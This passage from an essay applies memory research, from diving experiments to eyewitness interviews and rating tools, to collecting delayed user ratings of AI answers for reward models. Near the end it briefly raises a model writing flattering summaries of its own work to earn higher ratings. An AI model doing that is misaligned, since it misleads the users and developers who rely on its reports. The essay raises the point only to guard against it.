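Divers recalled about 46% more words in the place where they had learned them. Moving between land and water might have distracted them, so Godden and Baddeley ran a second experiment in which divers learned and recalled words on land but, in one session, went for a short dive in between. They recalled 8.7 words with the dive and 8.4 without it, which suggests that distraction did not cause the difference in the first experiment.

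Conditions were hard to control because Godden and Baddeley tested divers at whatever site and time suited a diving holiday. Nobody could watch the divers underwater, so some might have written words down early, though the researchers thought this unlikely.

*The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory* (Murre, 2021) repeated the experiment with 16 divers in Amsterdam and did not find the effect. Divers recalled more of the words they had learned on land, whether they were tested on land or underwater. They recalled words learned underwater better on land than underwater, the opposite of the original result. After Murre corrected the statistical analysis in a 2022 addendum, the combination of learning place and recall place now made a significant difference (p = .017), but still not in the pattern that Godden and Baddeley had found.

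Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Murre used a heated indoor pool 1.8 metres deep, which differs less from dry land than cold open water does. The divers completed all four conditions in about an hour and a half, so words from earlier lists may have interfered with later ones. They also left the learning place during every four-minute wait, even when they would return to it. A television crew filmed the whole day. The underwater loudspeaker may have made words harder to take in, although an instructor in the pool reported that they were clear.

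Murre chose 16 divers because the original effect was very large, with an estimated d of at least 2.7. A sample of that size was almost certain to detect such an effect, but it would detect a true benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations only about one time in five. The replication is therefore good evidence against a very large effect that appears in any pair of wet and dry places, but very weak evidence against a small one.

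Other replication attempts are rare. FORRT's replication database lists only Murre's in its entry *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments*. In *The Use of Virtual Reality In a Replication of Godden and Baddeley*, Bibik, Arnett and colleagues (2026) simulated the two environments with virtual-reality goggles and also failed to reproduce the original result. However, people wearing a headset stay dry and breathe normally, unlike divers underwater.

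### The average effect of surroundings

Most experiments have used ordinary rooms. Smith and Vela's 2001 meta-analysis of 93 effect sizes found that people remember slightly more in their original surroundings (average d = 0.28). At that size, a random person tested in the original surroundings would outscore one tested elsewhere about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit.

A newer meta-analysis, *Context reinstatement effects in younger and older adults' memory* (2026), combined 33 studies with 2,177 participants and found nearly the same average benefit, 0.32. Younger and older adults benefited equally, but *The relative value of environmental context reinstatement in free recall* (Fernández and Alonso, 2001) reported two experiments in which returning to the original room helped older people and not younger ones. The 2026 meta-analysis also found the benefit tended to be smaller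 when people took the test in a different but familiar place. Users who rate an old conversation from their own sofa may therefore remember it almost as well as they would at the desk where they had it.

The experiments behind these averages had widely differing results. According to Smith, Handy and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of similarity on environmental context cueing*, surroundings matter more when people connect them with the material while learning it, and less when people concentrate on connecting the items with each other. Surroundings also matter more when the test offers few other cues. Free recall, where people write down whatever they can remember, offers almost none. A recognition test shows people the item itself. Researchers once thought that surroundings had no effect on recognition tests, but several later studies have found one.

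Rating an output from memory is more like free recall, while rating it with the output shown is more like recognition. Restoring the user's surroundings should therefore add little once the output is on screen. Exam results also suggest that the room often doesn't matter. Smith and colleagues cite several studies in which students did no worse on exams taken outside their usual classroom.

Imagining the original surroundings can partly replace returning to them. Smith and Vela found that the difference in memory between people tested in the original room and people tested in a new one shrank when people mentally restored the original context, presumably because this gave people in the new room some of the same cues. In Fernández and Alonso's second experiment, however, instructions to imagine the original room improved older people's recall but not younger people's.

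Replaying a video of a place can improve recall much more than returning people to the original room. Smith and colleagues showed 99 students 30 words, each printed over its own five-second video of an everyday scene, such as a kitchen or a basketball game. The students rated how well each word went with its scene, without knowing that a memory test would follow. They later tried to recall the words while watching some of the original videos, some new footage of the original places, and some videos of unfamiliar places. They recalled words best with the original video, and next best with new footage of the same place. In a similar earlier experiment by Smith and Manzano, people recalled words more than five times as often when the matching video appeared.

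Smith and colleagues designed this method to produce large effects. They paired each scene with only one word, and the task made students think about the two together. A room where someone learns a whole list of words is a much weaker cue for any one of them. If the same holds for AI conversations, a reminder specific to one conversation should help more than a general one, such as the time of day when the user usually chats.

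These results may not carry over to delayed ratings, because the divers waited only four minutes and the students less than one, while a delayed rating comes hours or weeks later. After that long, a reminder of the original context might help more, because people have forgotten more, or help less, because they have forgotten the surroundings too.

Context also means different things in these experiments. The word "whisky" changed how people understood WATER, whereas sitting underwater did not change what any word meant. A user's goal is more like "whisky", because it affects what counts as a good answer. The benefit of reminding users of their goals may therefore be hard to predict from the small benefit of returning to a room.

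### The cognitive interview

Police interviewers use mental reinstatement as part of the cognitive interview, a method that the psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed in the 1980s. The interviewer asks the witness to

1. imagine being back at the scene, including the surroundings and how they felt;
2. report everything they remember, even details that are incomplete or seem trivial;
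3. go through the events in a different order, such as backwards;
4. describe the scene from another person's viewpoint.

*The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) reviewed 65 experiments from 25 years of research and found that the cognitive interview greatly increased the number of correct details witnesses reported and slightly increased the number of errors. An earlier meta-analysis, also called *The cognitive interview*, covered 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees. Compared with a control interview, the method increased correct details by d = 0.87 and incorrect ones by d = 0.28.

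Each of these figures is relative to its own spread, so they do not show that witnesses added three correct details for every wrong one. In an invented example, a witness gives 40 correct details and 8 wrong ones in an ordinary interview, but 55 correct and 11 wrong in a cognitive interview. The police learn more from the cognitive interview, but 83% of the details are correct in both, so any single detail is equally likely to be true.

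It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from imagining the scene. The method combines four techniques, and one of them, telling people to report everything, would alone lead them to mention details they might otherwise leave out, including some wrong ones. A developer who only asks users to picture the original conversation should not expect the full benefit.

The extra errors may matter more for ratings than for police work. Detectives can check a witness's statement that the car was green against other evidence. If a user wrongly remembers that an assistant ignored a question and lowers the score from 4 to 3, the developer sees only the 3.

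### Cues that mislead

A reminder can add to a memory as well as revive it. In an experiment that Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer published in 1974, 150 students watched a film of a car crash. The researchers asked one group how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked another group the same question with the word "hit" instead. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 32% of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 14% of the "hit" group and 12% of students who had not been asked about speed.

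A researcher who asks "How annoying was it when the assistant got your train time wrong?" makes the same mistake, by telling users about an error they may never have noticed and assuming that it annoyed them. Asking "What do you remember about the conversation?" is safer, though users who have forgotten it may have nothing to say.

Misleading details can also come from other people. Suppose that Alice, the student with the faulty travel plan, hears a friend complain that the assistant ignored her budget. She may later remember noticing this when she first read the plan. The complaint would then have distorted her memory of her first reaction. It could still make her rating of the plan's usefulness more accurate if the friend is right, but it would make the rating less accurate if the friend is wrong.

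Familiar surroundings can make people more likely to say they remember something, without improving their memory. Smith and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Hockley in which people studied words printed over pictures, then tried to pick them out from a mix of old and new words. When a word appeared on its original picture or a similar one, people more often said they had studied it, whether or not they had.

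Researchers separate real memory from a general readiness to say yes with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of old words that people call old, and the false alarm rate is the share of new words that they call old. The function z converts each share to a position on a bell curve. Suppose a familiar picture raises hits from 70% to 80% and false alarms from 20% to 30%. Then d′ is 0.52 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.37 before and 0.84 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.37 after. People recognize more of the old words, but they are no better at telling old from new. The pictures in Hockley's experiment did not change d′ either.

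A study that counted only correct memories would have missed this. A developer would also miss it if they showed users their old chat window and only checked whether more of them said they remembered the conversation, since some may just find the window familiar. Giving extra weight to ratings from users who feel sure could then make the reward model worse, because the reminder may have increased their confidence without improving their accuracy.

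### Remembering facts and recovering a judgement

In all these experiments, the researchers could check people's memories against a word list or a film. There is no correct answer to check a rating against. The nearest equivalent is the immediate rating, which the researchers did not collect.

Remembering more details should sometimes bring a late rating closer to the immediate one. In the word-list study by Aldrovandi and colleagues, for example, people's ratings rose after a ten-second delay in which they forgot an unpleasant word. A cue that reminded them of the word would probably have undone the rise.

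But remembering more details can move a rating away from the original. In an invented example, a user scores answers by starting at 3, adding half a point for each good feature and subtracting half a point for each bad one. An answer with four good features and two bad ones gets a 4. A month later the user remembers only two of the good features but still gives it a 4, because the two good and two bad features they forgot cancel out. A reminder then brings back one more good feature and both bad ones, and the score falls to 3.5. The user now remembers five of the six features instead of two, but the rating is a less accurate record of the first reaction.

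Reminders could also interfere with users' memory of their original verdict. If a survey first asks for every detail, users may use those details to form a new verdict by current standards instead of reporting the old one. A developer who wants the original judgement might do better to ask for it before offering any reminders.

Restoring the context also does not remove what a user has learned since. If Alice pictures the evening when she first read her travel plan, she may remember why she gave it a 5, but she will still know that its hotel prices were wrong.

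## Rebuilding the context in surveys and rating tools

Survey researchers often have to ask people about days that nobody recorded. In several of their methods, people go back over the original events before reporting on them, much as a developer might restore the context of an old AI answer. A good test of such a method needs a record made at the time and a comparison group that answers without the extra help. Few of the tests below have both, and none involves AI outputs.

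### Diaries and calendars

In the day reconstruction method, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced in 2004, people first divide the previous day into episodes and note when each one began and ended. They then answer questions about each episode, such as what they were doing, who was there and how they felt. When Kahneman and colleagues used the method with 909 employed women in Texas, the women's reported tiredness rose and fell over the day much as it had in a momentary-assessment study of different people. Because the participants were different, the match is weak evidence that any one woman remembered her day correctly.

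Dockray and colleagues ran a closer test in 2010 with 94 working women, who reported their feelings six times a day and reconstructed the same day in a diary at its end. After correction for measurement noise, the correlations across people between the two kinds of report ranged from 0.58 for stress on a working day to 0.90 for happiness on a day off. The study had no group that skipped the diary, so it can't show how much the reconstruction helped. For the pain patients described earlier, plain end-of-day ratings without a diary matched momentary reports at least as closely, so people may not need much help recalling feelings from only a few hours before.

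Event history calendars cover months or years. The interviewer and the respondent fill in a grid, with time along one side and separate rows for topics such as homes, jobs and relationships. They use events the person remembers well, such as moving house, to date the others. In 2001 Belli, Shay and Stafford randomly assigned members of a long-running American household survey to a calendar interview or an ordinary list of questions, then compared the answers with what the same people had reported a year earlier. Calendar answers matched the earlier reports more closely on moves, income and weeks of unemployment, but the calendar also led people to overreport jobs and new household members.

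Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that reconstruction itself can improve reports of dates and amounts. Part of the gain may come from reasoning, since someone who remembers when they moved can work out when a job started. People can't use the same kind of reasoning to work out how much they liked an answer.

The timeline follow-back applies the calendar to drinking. An interviewer goes through a calendar with the person, marks holidays, birthdays and other memorable dates, and asks how many drinks they had each day. *Ecological Momentary Assessment and Alcohol Use Disorder Treatment* (Morgenstern, Kuerbis and Muench, 2014) reviews studies that compared these calendars with daily automated phone calls in which people report their drinking. Among nine people seeking treatment, the two records agreed poorly on how much someone drank on a given day, even when the calendar went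 back only two weeks. Totals agreed better, though people reported more drinking in the calls than on a 12-week calendar. A six-week comparison with 28 patients also found poor agreement on daily patterns, but no significant difference in overall drinking. Searles and colleagues (2002) found that people underestimated their drinking on the calendar, and that heavier drinkers did so more.

A reconstruction can have the right total but rank the days wrongly. Suppose someone has 0, 4, 0, 6 and 2 drinks from Monday to Friday, but reconstructs the week as 3, 1, 2, 4 and 2. Both add up to 12, but the reconstruction has more drinks on Monday than on Tuesday, when the reverse is true. That may not matter for a clinical trial, and in one trial the calendar and the calls led to the same conclusions about treatment. But if a rater reversed two answers in the same way, a reward model trained on choices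 between individual answers would learn the wrong preference.

### Replaying the interaction

Unlike a calendar, a recording can restore the details of an episode in their original order. Researchers who study couples have long filmed a conversation and then had each partner rate their feelings while watching it. The method relies on people feeling some of the original emotion again as they watch.

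In *CORAE*, Sack, Parreira and colleagues (2023) describe a browser tool for this kind of rating. They tested it on 12 pairs of strangers, each made up of one liberal and one conservative. Each pair had up to ten minutes on a video call to agree on the main causes of poverty. Afterwards, participants filled in a survey that included a single score for how agreeable their partner had seemed. Participants then watched the recording and used the arrow keys to rate their partner from −7 (disagreeable) to +7 (agreeable) as it played. The replay showed only the partner's face, so that people were not distracted by their own.

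The replay ratings correlated with the single score at 0.72. With 24 people, the true correlation could easily be from about 0.45 to 0.87. They had also given the single score only minutes earlier, so they may have rated the replay to match it.

The way Sack and colleagues summarized each replay affects the result too. They added the ratings up over time, fitted a straight line to the running total and used its slope. A constant rating of +5 gives a slope of 5, so the slope is a kind of average, but an uneven one. For a conversation of length T, the weight of a rating at time t, relative to an ordinary average, is

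weight = 6t(T − t) / T²

This is 1.5 at the midpoint, 0.54 a tenth of the way in and zero at either end. Someone whose opinion rose steadily from −5 to +5 would have the same slope, 0, as someone whose opinion fell steadily from +5 to −5. If endings count for more in overall judgements, as the peak-end rule predicts, these two people would give very different final scores.

The study didn't compare replay ratings with ratings made during the conversation, and everyone watched the replay straight away. Sack and colleagues argue that rating during the call could make people behave less naturally. They also concede that someone who knows how a conversation ended may find it hard to ignore that when rating the beginning.

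After a long session with a coding agent, a developer could replay the screen as the user saw it and ask the user to rate each step. The user would then see each step before its consequences appeared. This would help most with mistakes in the middle of the session, which a single final score tends to miss. But a user who remembers that step 12 broke the program could still rate step 5 lower for leading to it.

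### Photographs, logs and sketches

In some diary studies, participants take a photo or write a few words when something happens, then use the photo or note as a reminder when they complete the full entry later. This takes less effort at the time, but it misses moments whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because participants have to recognize right away that a moment is worth recording.

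In *Reconstruction and Reflection of Positive Experiences through Resurfacing Laughter-indexed Everyday Moments*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had participants wear a small camera on their glasses during recording sessions, then used software to pick out the moments when someone laughed. In a preliminary study, 12 people each reviewed two of their own moments from a week of recordings, starting with only the sound of the laughter. The researchers then added four layers of context, each more specific than the last. When another 12 people used the full system for three weeks, the laughter could bring back the mood of a moment even when they didn't fully remember what had happened. They used the other material to reconstruct those episodes and to explore ones they already remembered.

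If a recording brings back a mood but not the memory of the episode, that mood is a risky basis for a late rating, because the person may be reacting to the recording now. The study didn't set out to measure how closely the revived feelings matched the originals. In earlier work on a wearable camera, published in 2007, Abigail Sellen and colleagues distinguished between remembering an event and knowing that it happened. Someone who sees a photo of an empty plate can infer that they had lunch even if they don't remember eating it. Similarly, a user may read an old chat log, conclude that they must have been pleased, and report that conclusion as a memory.

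iScale, a survey tool by Karapanos, Martens and Hassenzahl, asks people to draw how their opinion of a product changed over the time they have owned it and to describe the experiences behind the line. Compared with free recall, people using iScale reported more experiences in richer detail, and their accounts were more consistent when they repeated the exercise. Consistency is not the same as accuracy, since a drawing task can lead someone to the same tidy but mistaken story twice. Checking for that would take opinions collected while people were still getting to know the product.

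### Reminders in rating tools

Two lines of research tested reminders for people scoring films. In *The Design Space of Opinion Measurement Interfaces*, Nobarany, Oram and colleagues (2012) first watched seven people rate films, restaurants and other things. All seven referred to similar items when explaining their ratings. One person gave a film 6 because it fell between two others she had just rated 5 and 8, and another changed his rating of one film after rating another.

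The researchers then built a ten-star scale that showed, for each number of stars, a film the user had already rated at that level. Sixteen people judged 20 films they had watched in the past three years. They used this scale, plain stars and two ranking tools, over four sessions about a day apart. Ten of the 16 liked the scale with examples best, and it was about as fast to use as plain stars. One participant said that with plain stars you have to ask yourself, "What's the definition of a 7 and an 8?"

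The study is much weaker evidence about accuracy. The researchers showed participants a summary of their judgements from each tool and asked them to rank the summaries by how well they represented their taste. Nine participants ranked the summary from the star tool with examples first, but pairwise tests showed a significant advantage over only one of the ranking tools. Participants also agreed little with each other, with an average correlation of about 0.22 between two participants' rankings. Nobody rated the same film twice with the same tool, so the study can't measure consistency directly.

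That less successful ranking tool placed each film by a series of choices between two films, which is closer to how developers collect preference data. People found some pairs impossible to compare, for example when one film was funny and the other had a great story, and several admitted to choosing arbitrarily. One bad choice can put a film far from where it belongs. Placing a film in a list of 15 takes four choices, so if each has a 10% chance of being wrong, all four are right only 66% of the time. A tool for late ratings should therefore let people say they have no preference.

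In *Rating support interfaces to improve user experience and recommender accuracy*, Nguyen, Kluver and colleagues (2013) compared two kinds of reminder. One showed tags describing features of the film, chosen for the individual user, and the other showed exemplars, which were films the user had rated before. They concluded that exemplars helped people rate more consistently and improved the quality of the data. Nguyen's thesis, *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies* (2016), compares four rating interfaces and also attributes the improvement to exemplars.

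Neither work's abstract gives the size of the effect or reports a benefit from tags. The abstracts therefore provide no good evidence that reminders of content made ratings more consistent, though they don't prove that reminders never do. A tag may describe something the viewer never noticed or remembers without help.

Exemplars probably work by helping users apply the rating scale consistently. A user who is unsure whether a film deserves 3 or 4 stars can see that it was better than one they gave a 3 and worse than one they gave a 4. Exemplars don't restore any memory of the film, so if the user has forgotten a weak ending, they will help the user give the same inflated score twice. They should also matter less when users choose directly between two answers, because a shift in the scale affects both answers equally.

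In the illustrative equation for late ratings, exemplars would reduce the noise and any drift in the scale, while a good reminder of the episode would raise k, the share of the original difference that the rater retains. The user in the earlier example expects a 3, first rated an answer 4.5 and, with k at 0.6, now rates it 3.9. A reminder that raises k to 0.8 would bring the late score to 4.2. If the reminder's wording also lowers the score by half a point, the result is 3.7, which is further from 4.5 than the 3.9 given without a reminder.

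### When reconstruction should improve accuracy

Five conditions follow from this research and the memory experiments described earlier. A late rating is accurate here if it is close to the rating the person gave, or would have given, at the time.

Cues tend to help people remember an experience when they were part of it. Thomson and Tulving tested this principle, called encoding specificity, with word lists. A user's own prompt and the file they were working on qualify, but a list of the answer's strengths that someone compiled afterwards does not. The word-list experiments had exceptions, so the principle is a useful guide more than a strict rule.

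Reminders may work better when each one is tied to a single episode. The videos that Smith and colleagues paired with single words were much better reminders than a return to the original room usually is. This could also explain why people using drinking calendars get totals roughly right but single days wrong, since a birthday marks a week better than it marks each evening in it. This explanation is an inference, because the studies didn't vary how specific the reminders were.

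*The cue is a record made at the time.* Loftus and Palmer changed what people remembered of a car crash by changing one verb in a question. A later summary of a conversation contains many such word choices, which could change what a rater remembers. No study appears to have compared transcripts with later summaries as cues for ratings, so applying their finding to summaries is also an inference.

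*The rater had a view at the time.* Jameson and colleagues write in *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems* that a person rating something summarizes whatever associations come to mind at that moment. They may retrieve an earlier evaluation or only infer what it must have been. If they never made one, they have nothing to retrieve. The PRISM annotator who gave the same greeting three very different scores probably had no view for a reminder to bring back.

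A survey can ask people for the view they held at the time. In the happiness study by Scharbert and colleagues, people came closer to their momentary reports when they estimated what they had answered at the time than when they rated the whole period. As a general rule for collecting ratings, Jameson and colleagues suggest deciding in what situation a user's rating would best show whether a recommendation had succeeded, then making the real rating situation as similar to that as possible. For example, a system meant to predict how people feel right after a meal would ask them right after a meal, not the next day.

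Meeting all five conditions doesn't guarantee success. The AttuneBench annotator who returned to one of their own conversations seems to have met them all, but still failed to reproduce many of their original choices. The test covered a single conversation, but it is the only direct one of this kind on AI outputs.

### A procedure for an old AI answer

Suppose a developer wants to know what Alice thought of her travel plan when she first read it a month ago. The procedure below is an inference from the conditions above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

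1. Show Alice only the title and date of the conversation. Ask whether she remembers what she thought of the plan, and if she does, ask for the score. This gives her a chance to report a stored verdict before new details change it.
2. Show her own prompt, and ask what she needed and what she already knew or had booked.
3. Show the exchange as it first appeared, up to the answer in question and no further.
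4. Ask what score she would have given just after reading it. Let her reply that she doesn't know.
5. Only then ask what has happened since, and what score she would give the plan now.

Alice might report a 4 at step 1, a 5 at step 4 and a 2 at step 5. If the reward model should predict how useful plans turn out to be, the developer should use the 2. Choosing between the 4 and the 5 is harder, because the 4 may reflect hindsight and the 5 may be a fresh reaction to a well-written page. The developer should keep both, along with her answer about whether she remembered the conversation.

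| What to restore | What it does | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Identifies the episode in the user's own words | Rewording it |
| Full exchange up to the answer | Shows what the user had already asked for and received | Including later messages, such as complaints |
| Competing answer | Restores the choice the user faced | Adding an answer the user never saw |
| Goal | Restores what counted as a good answer | Telling the user what the goal was |
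| Task state | Shows what the user still needed | Using the current version of a file |
| Rating instructions and scale | Keeps the standard the same | Using examples rated under newer instructions |

The competing answer matters because people judge an item partly by comparing it with those shown around it, as the film raters did. If Alice originally chose between a cheap plan and a comfortable one, a late rating of the cheap plan alone doesn't measure the same judgment. If she saw only one plan, adding a second would make the first look better or worse than it did then.

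A developer who wants the user's first impression should withhold the outcome. For Alice, this means leaving out the hotel bill and any message in which she came back to complain. Hiding these can't remove what she already knows, so the late reports least affected by the outcome will come from users who haven't yet found out how the answer turned out. A developer who instead wants to know how useful the plan was should show the bill.

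Surveys and rating tools should also hide the earlier score, because people may accept whatever they are shown as their own view, as most did in Wu's experiment. Exemplars don't create this problem if they come from other conversations.

### Summaries written by AI

Few people will reread the log of a three-hour agent session to give one score. An AI-written summary is an obvious substitute, and BITE already shows users a summary of related activity beside the original answer. But a good memory cue should be a record from the time, which a summary is not. A summary may also be too vague if it reduces a distinctive session to "the assistant fixed several bugs".

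Omissions are a more serious problem than vagueness. Suppose an agent made three mistakes and the summary mentions one. A user who had noticed all three may now remember only that one and give a higher score than they would have without a summary. If the summary mentions a mistake the user never noticed, the user may give a lower score, which would be better informed but a less accurate record of their experience.

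Having the rated model write the summary also creates a conflict of interest. If training rewards a model for high late ratings, it also rewards flattering accounts of the model's own work. Liang and colleagues found a similar weakness in immediate ratings. A separate model could write the summary, but it is safer to use AI only to select excerpts. It could pick out the user's own messages, the points where the user stopped or corrected the agent, and the final result, then show each one verbatim with a link to the full log. The selection can be biased too, but the user at least sees the original text.

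Most of these difficulties don't arise if users write notes at the time. Alice, for example, can write "need something cheap, nervous about connections" in a few seconds, and the note records a goal that may not appear in the transcript.

### Privacy

The details that identify an episode are often the ones people least want to share. In reviewing earlier work on memory tools, Fang and colleagues note that too much context can expose sensitive material, burden the user, and constrain how they interpret the memory. An AI conversation may concern an illness or the behavior of a colleague who hasn't agreed to have it shared.

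BITE reduces how much data users expose by asking for consent in stages. Gebreegziabher and colleagues kept each participant's browsing history in the participant's own browser. At the follow-up rating, BITE showed the period between the original conversation and the later email, and asked whether the user would share the browsing from that period. It uploaded nothing from outside that period. A rating tool could go further and use all the context on the user's device, so that the company receives only the new score.

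Asking for consent may also change who responds. People could be more willing to reopen a conversation about hotels than one about a divorce, and the late ratings would then overrepresent topics like hotels. Users may not want even a conversation's title to appear on a shared screen, so a tool should let them exclude conversations in advance. Companies would also have to keep old conversations long enough to show them again, which conflicts with deleting data promptly.

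### The cost compared with asking sooner

Restoring the context takes time, and the alternative is often a single click at the end of the conversation. We can compare the two using the earlier result that, for close pairs, the information in each choice is proportional to (1 − 2e)². The flip rates and times below are invented.

| Type of choice | Flip rate | Choices needed to match 1,000 immediate ones | Time per choice | Total rating time |
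|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 10% | 1,000 | 10 seconds | 3 hours |
| From memory, no reminders | 30% | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 22 hours |
| Late, with context restored | 20% | 1,800 | 60 seconds | 30 hours |

In this example, reminders make each late choice 2.25 times as informative but take three times as long, so collecting more choices without them would give the same information in less time. Reminders would save time only if they kept the time per choice under 45 seconds. The developer might still prefer them if only 2,000 suitable conversations exist, or if people forget some features of an answer more than others, since more data won't correct the resulting error. Immediate choices would give the same information in far less time than late choices with or without reminders.

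Drinking research also gives some support for asking sooner. Morgenstern and colleagues describe a study of 89 people seeking treatment, in which daily phone reports of confidence and readiness to change predicted how much people drank over the next eight weeks, while standard questionnaires on the same subjects did not. But people miss calls, and the calendars are relatively complete, so treatment studies that use daily calls tend to collect calendar data too.

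Developers could combine immediate and reconstructed ratings in the same way. They could collect a quick score and an optional note at the time, and ask for a reconstructed rating only if a conversation has no score. They would still need a late rating when they care about the outcome, but then they should restore the context to remind users what they asked for, and ask how well the answer served them.
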